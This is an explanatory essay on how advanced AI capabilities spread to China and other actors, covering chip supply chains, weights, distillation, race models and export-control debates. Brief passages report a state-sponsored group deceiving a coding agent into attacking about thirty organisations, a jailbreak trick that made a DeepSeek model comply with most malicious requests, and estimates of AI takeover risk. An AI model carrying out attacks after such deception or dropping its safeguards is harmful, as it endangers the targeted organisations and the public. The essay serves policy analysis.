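# The spread of advanced AI to China and other actors, and whether safe development can survive it

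## What is spreading, by which routes, and to whom

Proliferation is the spread of advanced AI capabilities from the few companies that first built them to other companies, governments and private groups. The programs that have these capabilities, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are called general-purpose models because they can write software, summarise documents or look for flaws in a computer network, depending on what the user asks for. The most capable models at any time are called frontier models. Most come from the United States, with China closest behind, so most of the policy debate is about China. The same chips, files and know-how also reach US allies, poorer states and criminals.

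Spread matters for safety because testing and repairing a model takes time. A developer well ahead of its rivals can take that time and still be in front. Its lead is the time a rival would need to match what the developer can do now. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that China's best models trailed the American frontier by several months or more.

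### How a frontier model is made

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning very large amounts of text, images and code. In pre-training, chips process billions or trillions of these examples and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network, until its outputs fit the data. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts. Post-training then uses less computing power but more labour. Staff write or check examples, and the developer rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The finished model is a file of weights, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

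Compute means computing power, and it is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The research institute Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips that each sustained 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what smaller states can afford, reports that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts.

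Running a finished model (inference) takes far fewer resources than training one. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they fill roughly 1.5 terabytes, which fits in the memory of eight current Nvidia chips, and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server that can run it. An organisation that could never train such a model can therefore still run one, though only at low volume. Serving millions of users takes far more hardware, and so does letting the model reason at length before it answers, which has produced many recent gains in capability.

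Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that algorithmic progress alone halves the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same capability needs an eighth as much compute after two years, even without better chips. A follower whose hardware does not improve can therefore still build what the leaders had some time ago, provided it learns the new methods and has people who can apply them.

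### Who makes the chips

No country can make a leading AI chip alone. The main American designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the processors and packages them with stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). To make the most advanced processors, TSMC needs lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo. Japan supplies materials. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned compilation, credits it with over 90% of wafers and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern, though that figure needs a better source.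 The United States and friendly countries also control many lesser-known inputs, as Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Because each step has so few suppliers, a handful of governments can block the whole chain, which makes chip controls possible. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. It has to expose each layer several times on older ones, which, Chan explains, ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

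### The routes

**Chips** cross borders as freight, and some are smuggled. Governments restrict them mainly through export licences, which give permission to send a controlled item to a particular country or buyer. The United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines bound for China since October 2022. No government can recall a chip after delivery, but the chip becomes less useful for frontier training as training runs grow. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cluster big enough for this year's largest run will provide only a fifth of the computing power needed for next year's. Cutting off supply therefore has little effect at first and a growing one later, unless the buyer finds chips elsewhere or learns to make them.

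**Rented compute** requires no shipment, because a company can use chips in a data centre abroad over the internet (remote access). The data centre's owner can end the lease, and a government can order it to. But the tenant will already have a copy of any model weights it has trained, since weights are a file.

**Weights** are the most complete form in which capability spreads, because anyone with them and enough chips can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. People often call these open-weight models "open source", even when the training data and code stay private. Publication is permanent. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but anyone determined can find a saved copy. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot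 make them install a fix.

Theft would also spread a model whose owner never meant to release it. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights. That is weak reassurance, because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it, and research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Most people use the strongest American models through **paid access**, sending requests over the internet while the weights stay with the developer. Governments can shut this route quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, anywhere, use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recount the episode, note that businesses in allied countries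 lost access without warning. International users got Fable back on 1 July.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so the student gains some of the teacher's skill without the developer needing access to the teacher's weights. This can be cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. If the teacher's owner closes a customer's account, that customer can't copy any more outputs through it but keeps the student already trained. Because distillation needs a stronger teacher, it can help a developer catch up with the leader but cannot, on its own, put that developer ahead.

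**Published methods** spread through papers, technical reports and code, and no one can withdraw them once they are out. In the 1990s the United States tried to contain strong encryption by classing it as a munition and restricting its export. Academics and open-source programmers spread the knowledge anyway, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in open-weight models. The comparison does not apply to chips, which cannot be copied like software. Methods also spread from China. Its developers publish their own advances, and Chan reports that American researchers recognise them as genuine.

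**People** carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run on 100,000 chips from collapsing. A state can refuse a visa or try to stop a researcher from leaving, but it cannot take back what someone already knows. That knowledge does go out of date quickly, and the person may return. The direction of movement seems to be shifting. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in 2025 alone.

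For most of these routes, a government can stop future transfers but can do little about transfers that have already happened, so it matters a good deal whether a control takes effect before or after the capability it is meant to hold back has spread.

### The actors

Five American developers have the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute in operation, and that all five together probably used under half. Much of the hardware belongs to cloud companies that rent it out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle then held about 71% of the total, so an outsider looking to rent compute would mostly deal with American firms.

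The most important Chinese developers here are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Export controls limit their access to chips, and they have less money than their American rivals. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan describes two responses. The first is to make models more efficient. Kimi K3, for instance, uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one fragment of text. The second is to publish weights, which wins users whom a Chinese company would struggle to reach with a paid service. In July 2026 Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Xinhua is a state news agency and its article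 was celebratory, but it attributes the figure to Hugging Face, an American company. By late November Moonshot had released the full weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called the largest open model in the world. In October Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three big companies from other parts of China's technology industry had started building models from scratch, so an agreement that bound only today's four best-known developers would soon be out of date.

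Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have no models among the fifty top-ranked, which all come from the United States and China. But each controls something that chipmakers cannot do without, so American chip policy depends on their cooperation. The Dutch government, for example, has restricted exports of chipmaking machines under measures it first announced in 2023. AP's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand* described the measures as part of a US policy to limit China's access.

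Almost every other state depends on models built elsewhere. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute used to develop and run frontier systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no third country is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Several are spending heavily anyway. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and the European Union wants to raise €200 billion. But about 70% of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Running open-weight models on domestic machines is cheaper, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The appeal is clear after June 2026, since no foreign government can switch off a model that a state already holds. Many governments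 that don't want to race anyone therefore now have a reason to want open releases to continue.

Criminal gangs, terrorists and other non-state groups cannot train a frontier model, but they can download one, or open an account and deceive the model about what they are doing. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing and used it to attack roughly thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, but the tools around the model were mostly simple and open source, so a competent gang could probably have assembled them too. In July 2026 British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, which can be downloaded, could break through a simulated, weakly defended company network from start to finish in one attempt out of ten, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

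These groups will never negotiate an agreement, and export licences barely restrict them once a model's weights are public. Rival developers and states are easier to bind by law or treaty, but each one that catches up leaves a careful developer less time for safety work or becomes another party whose consent an agreement would need.

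## Why the spread of AI might make safe development impossible

If a rival close behind is willing to use a dangerous system untested, a careful developer's delay protects nobody for long. The argument that spread could make safe development impossible has three premises:

1. Making advanced AI safe takes time beyond the time needed to build it.
2. A developer can spend that extra time only if it is well ahead of its rivals, or if something binds them to wait as well.
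3. Spread shortens leads and adds parties that any agreement has to bind.

Careful development therefore cannot last once AI has spread beyond some point. That point depends on how long the safety work takes. Almost any lead is enough if the work takes a week, but a lead of several months, like the one Chan described over China, is of little use if it takes ten years.

A developer that is losing its lead may cut its testing for fear of being overtaken. Even if it keeps testing, someone less careful may release an unsafe system, and the developer's caution would not prevent the harm.

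### Origins in Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a stark version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He expects that ordinary science could work out how to build safe AI given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he argues that developers are working against a deadline and will get only one try with the first system powerful enough to kill everyone.

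Yudkowsky argues that the spread of AI sets a deadline for developing it safely. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Weaker actors, with smaller shares of the world's computing power, would follow. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building a weak, harmless system wouldn't stop the next developer from building a strong one. Yudkowsky concludes that whoever gets there first must use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one. His deliberately exaggerated example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He gives no basis for the two years or the five actors,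 so they are best read as a guess about how fast the capability would spread.

Three years earlier, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to Bostrom, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed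 them.

Two of Bostrom's cases bear directly on AI. In "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and because so many people are able to do it, somebody does. The other case needs only a few powerful states. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they feared a German bomb and might well have decided to take the risk. Everyone involved would rather avoid the risk, but they take it because a rival may not stop. Bostrom adds that one actor's greater caution achieves little if many careless actors soon get the same technology.

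Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nuclear history shows that dangerous technology does not always spread far. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons. Bostrom therefore advises against research into enriching uranium with lasers, which could make this scarce ingredient cheaper. The scarce ingredient for frontier AI is compute, and the amount needed for a given capability is already falling quickly.

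### Falling cost

Suppose the cost of building a system with a certain capability falls k-fold every year. If the leader spends its whole budget to build it today, a rival with 1/r of that budget can afford the same capability once the cost has fallen r-fold, which happens after t years, where k multiplied by itself t times equals r. Solving for t gives

t = ln(r) / ln(k)

If the cost of matching the leader's AI system falls fourfold each year, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's budget can afford to match it after 3.3 years. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the wait is 2 years. In either case, if the leader paid $500 million, the rival pays $5 million. The wait equals the leader's lead when money is the rival's only handicap.

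The formula also gives the budget a rival needs to catch up before the leader finishes making its system safe. If that work takes a year and k = 4, the leader finishes first only against rivals with less than a quarter of its budget. If it takes two years, the threshold falls to a sixteenth. At k = 10, the thresholds are a tenth and a hundredth. Yudkowsky's figure of five actors in two years is therefore about right if five others can raise between a hundredth and a sixteenth of what the leader spends, depending on k.

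Estimates of k vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts it at roughly 4, because the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. The 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the algorithmic part between 2 and 6. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that better algorithms and data cut training compute 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute any model had yet used to reach each of several capability levels, and found that this minimum halved about every two months.

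In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got a much lower figure of about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He gave most weight to the cost of running models, so his figure is only a rough guide to the cost of building them.

| Yearly fall in cost (k) | Source | Wait with 1/10 of the leader's budget | With 1/100 | With 1/1,000 |
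|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Tadepalli | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 4 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 | MIRI | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Only the row for k = 4 includes cheaper hardware. Adding it to Epoch AI's estimate would cut the two-year wait to 1.8 years.

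Epoch AI explains why nobody should rely heavily on any one of these numbers. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can reveal a long trend. One common method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and a critic has calculated that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than that method's estimate. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training. Even so, several methods give similar results, with the compute needed falling several-fold a year, which is fast enough for the argument to hold over a few years.

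A stronger objection is that small developers may benefit less from new methods than large ones, whereas the formula assumes they benefit equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get bigger, and a developer with a hundredth of the compute would benefit less from them. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below a frontier run, and did not measure gains from better data, so they cast doubt on the formula but don't refute it.

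Distillation, however, can shorten the wait for followers. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability while using about 3% of the compute. A follower that can copy from the leader's outputs may not have to wait for general progress. Followers can also increase their budgets. If k is 4 and the rival doubles its spending every year, the time needed to close a hundredfold gap drops from 3.3 years to 2.2.

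By the time a rival matches the leader's current systems, the leader will have better ones. This helps if the danger is that a rival will dominate, because dominance depends on who is ahead, and a leader can stay ahead indefinitely. But if the danger is a capability that lets anyone who has it kill millions, being ahead helps only if the leader can use its better systems to stop the others or protect their targets.

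In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) classes the fall in the compute required for training as almost impossible to reverse, and any legal cap on training compute would have to keep dropping to match it. He also points out that a finished model is far harder to contain than a training run, because it can run on so few chips and a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy.

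### The race model

The falling-cost formula leaves out how the leader responds when it sees a rival approaching. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a game. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

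A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

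Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, know each other's strength, and have an enmity e of 0.5. In equilibrium, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. The weaker team has no reason to undercut this level of safety. The leader's score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3 to win. Its AI would then have about a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is half of 0.6, which is also 0.3.

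If the leader tried to be more careful and chose a safety level of 0.7, the weaker team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would give the weaker team a payoff of about 0.4, while letting the leader win would give it only 0.35, so it would choose the lower safety level and win. The leader knows this and settles for 0.6.

If the leader's advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity rises to 1 while the lead stays at 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety. The model thus makes premise 2 exact: how careful a developer can be depends on its lead, and it needs a longer lead when its rival is more hostile.

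The paper's equilibrium also gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. The results for μ = 1 are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

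More teams raise the risk in every column, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

Unexpectedly, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. At full enmity and μ = 2, it is 33% if they know only their own and 42% if they know everyone's, because two teams that can see they are level will both cut safety sharply.

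The model supports conclusions about the direction of each effect, but these percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on μ, which nobody has measured for AI. With two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, for example, raising μ from 1 to 5 lowers the risk from 67% to 19%.

Teams in the model cut safety even though a disaster gives every team zero, which partly answers the objection that no sane developer would race towards a disaster that would kill it too. The objection has force if disaster would be far worse than defeat, which in the model means low enmity. With e = 0.1, the risk for two teams that know each other's capabilities falls from 67% to about 10%. The argument therefore depends on racers who think losing is nearly as bad as catastrophe, or who do not believe a catastrophe will happen. The model leaves out such disbelief, because every team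 in it knows exactly how risky its own system is. A developer that overrates its precautions would be more dangerous than the model predicts.

The model also assumes that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves a state's odds. If one state is ahead by 0.3 after subtracting its safety effort, it wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 86% at 6 and almost always at 20. Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because reducing safety effort then improves a state's odds by more.

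Including luck changes the result on information. Learning a rival's capability can reveal a wide gap, which calms both sides, or a narrow one, which alarms them. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the threshold is about 6, and below it public knowledge makes the race safer. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they find that states that don't even know their own capability run no more risk than states that know only their own.

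The historical examples suggest that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4, so better information might have prevented some of the rush. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed Washington that a rival was just ahead and made it hurry. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. If being slightly ahead in AI does not decide the race, publishing test results about rivals' models may reduce the pressure to cut corners.

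Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either state's experiments can cause the disaster, not just the winner's. Both states are then less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while the other's carelessness can undo them. In the no-information case, with full enmity and equal influence over the outcome, each state may choose only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered. These races are closer to the situation created by the spread of AI, in which several developers hold dangerous systems at once.

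Spread could also remove a reason for restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. In the model, a trailing state holds back unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. For very hostile rivals, Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite work by Stafford and colleagues that points the opposite way, with a wider gap making the race riskier.

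### Many actors

Even without a race, the risk of disaster grows with the number of actors. Suppose each actor able to build a dangerous system has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster among n actors is then 1 − 0.95^n, which is 5% for one actor, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. To keep the total at 5% with twenty actors, each would have to reduce its own risk to about a quarter of one percent. Repeated attempts also add to the total, so if five actors each take the 5% risk once a year, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 64% after four years.

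The weakest assumption here is that the actors' risks are independent. If all twenty use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, they may all fail or all succeed, and in the extreme case twenty actors are no riskier than one. Partial overlap puts the total somewhere in between. If 3 percentage points of each actor's 5% risk come from a flaw they all share, and the rest from its own mistakes, the total for twenty actors is 36%. Open-weight models make shared flaws more likely, since many users build on the same files. But an actor that removes a model's safeguards adds its own risk, and weaker or more reckless actors may well exceed 5%. Later actors could also learn from earlier accidents, if those accidents were small enough to survive.

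The calculation also assumes that no actor stops another. If the first actor to succeed can prevent the others from trying, as Yudkowsky's pivotal act is meant to, the total stays near 5%. States may also restrain one another by bargaining. *The IAEA Solution*, another formal model of technology races, describes a pact that can be self-enforcing, in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact requires rivals who can negotiate and have something to lose, which excludes terrorists and anyone else whom Bostrom would expect to seek destruction for its own sake.

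Even if all AI developers mean well, the risk that at least one takes a harmful step grows with their number. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take a step that affects them all. Each agent estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for the group. If each of N agents independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

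"The Unilateralist's Curse" considers a harmful step that any one of several agents can take alone. In its example, the step has a true value of −1, and each agent estimates that value with a typical error (the standard deviation) of 1. A single agent wrongly takes the step 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits this pattern closely, because one developer's decision is enough and nobody can undo it. The paper's historical example is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who saw in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction. He first resolved to tell no one, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project.

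The curse also affects agreements. When a treaty needs every party's consent, any party can block it, so the one most pessimistic about it decides. If each of twenty governments had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the chance that at least one would reject it would again be 64%. A treaty that can enter into force without everyone's consent avoids this problem, but it doesn't bind those that refuse to join.

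Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents could pool their information, vote, or defer to an existing institution. An agent that can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally common, two agents should each act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and four agents only at 1 or more. Biologists acted collectively in 1974, when a large group in the United States agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. That worked among colleagues who could identify and talk to one another. Rival AI companies in different countries are harder to bring together, and an anonymous user who has downloaded a model may never hear of a request to stop.

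*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* considers an objection to its own argument, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, for example, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. The paper replies that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. For AI, the objection is strongest where errors can be corrected. A useful but flawed program can be withdrawn or replaced, but a single catastrophic release could outweigh the gains from many good ones.

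### Which premise each response disputes

Supporters of chip controls mostly accept the argument, but they try to change the situation premise 3 describes by slowing the spread of hardware, so that the leader keeps enough time for safety work. Some opponents of the controls would sell chips to rivals, and doubt that withholding them preserves a lead for long.

Barnett and others who want binding limits doubt that any lead will be long enough. They favor the alternative in premise 2, which is to bind every serious rival to wait, by treaty or, some of them say, by threat. They want to act soon because the number of parties that must be bound grows as AI spreads.

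A third camp denies that rivals have to behave as premise 2 describes. These critics think talk of a race creates much of the hostility that makes restraint look foolish. In terms of Armstrong's model, they think enmity is lower than governments assume, or would be if governments stopped fuelling it.

Others accept that advanced AI will continue to spread and that some developers will be careless, but dispute that this will lead to catastrophe. They want to prepare hospitals, computer networks and other likely targets so that society can withstand an unsafe system in the wrong hands. People can hold any of these positions without denying premise 1, though anyone who expects safety work to add little time has much less reason to worry about the other two premises.

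## Withholding chips from rivals, or selling to them

The United States could use its chip industry in two opposite ways to stay ahead of China. It could refuse to sell advanced chips to China, which would leave Chinese developers short of compute. Or it could sell enough chips to keep China from building a strong chip industry of its own. Anthropic is a prominent supporter of the first policy and Nvidia of the second. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants Chinese customers.

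### The case for withholding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) days after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones in some respects. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive probably in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, he thought it might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Without them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

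Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low cost was roughly what existing trends predicted, not proof, as many people thought, that good engineering could make up for a shortage of chips. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year, and he judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He also argued that when training gets cheaper, developers build stronger models for the same money instead of buying fewer chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about a billion dollars, some of them probably smuggled. Amodei did not think the controls were designed to stop trade on that scale, but hiding $10 billion or $100 billion worth of chips would be much harder.

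A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he tied the controls directly to safety. He thinks a general halt isn't achievable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. But he argues that denying those countries chips and chipmaking machines for a few years would give democracies a "buffer", which they could use to build AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. Laws and industry standards would govern the race between companies inside the democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had popularised a similar idea in his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on safety.

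Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if governments stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres to Chinese developers and curbed distillation. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Amodei had earlier told ChinaTalk that evenly matched rivals would have nothing to restrain them.

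Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful if they led. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead.

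### What a lead could buy

Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research has considered how much a lead would reduce the risk of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025) describes a plan for each of four levels of political will. Under Plan A, countries agree to slow AI development and enforce the agreement. Under Plan B, they have no such agreement, but the US government treats lengthening the American lead as a top security priority. Under Plan C, the government does little, and the leading company uses its own lead to work on safety. Plan D is roughly today's situation, in which the leading company won't give up much of its lead, but perhaps ten people inside it try to put safety measures in place.

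*The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Greenblatt's tentative estimates that the risk of AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. These are one researcher's judgements, and no data can confirm them yet, but the plans are useful for seeing what chip controls can and cannot do. Controls can supply the time that Plan B needs, but they do not make anyone use it for safety work. A company two years ahead of its nearest rival is still following Plan D if it releases every model as soon as it can.

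### What sales would do to the American advantage

In autumn 2025 the Trump administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip expected to have half the processing power of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) explains that halving the power would have made little difference, because AI developers link thousands of chips together. A Chinese company could match an American cluster of B300s by buying twice as many B30As, at a total cost about 20% higher.

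The Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated how much new compute the United States and China would each get in 2026 under different policies, counting every chip as a fraction or multiple of a B300. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. If no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would therefore gain 5.17 million B300 equivalents, 31 times as many as China.

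| Policy in 2026 | American chips reaching China (millions of B300 equivalents) | US advantage if chipmakers can expand supply | US advantage if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with 4% of output smuggled | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 1.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American chip companies sell China 45% | 3.1 | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

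The last column is lower because, when supply is fixed, every chip sent to China is one fewer for other buyers. The 4% figure for smuggling assumes that smugglers take the same share of output as in 2024. Smuggling at that rate would bring China more compute than all its own chipmakers produce.

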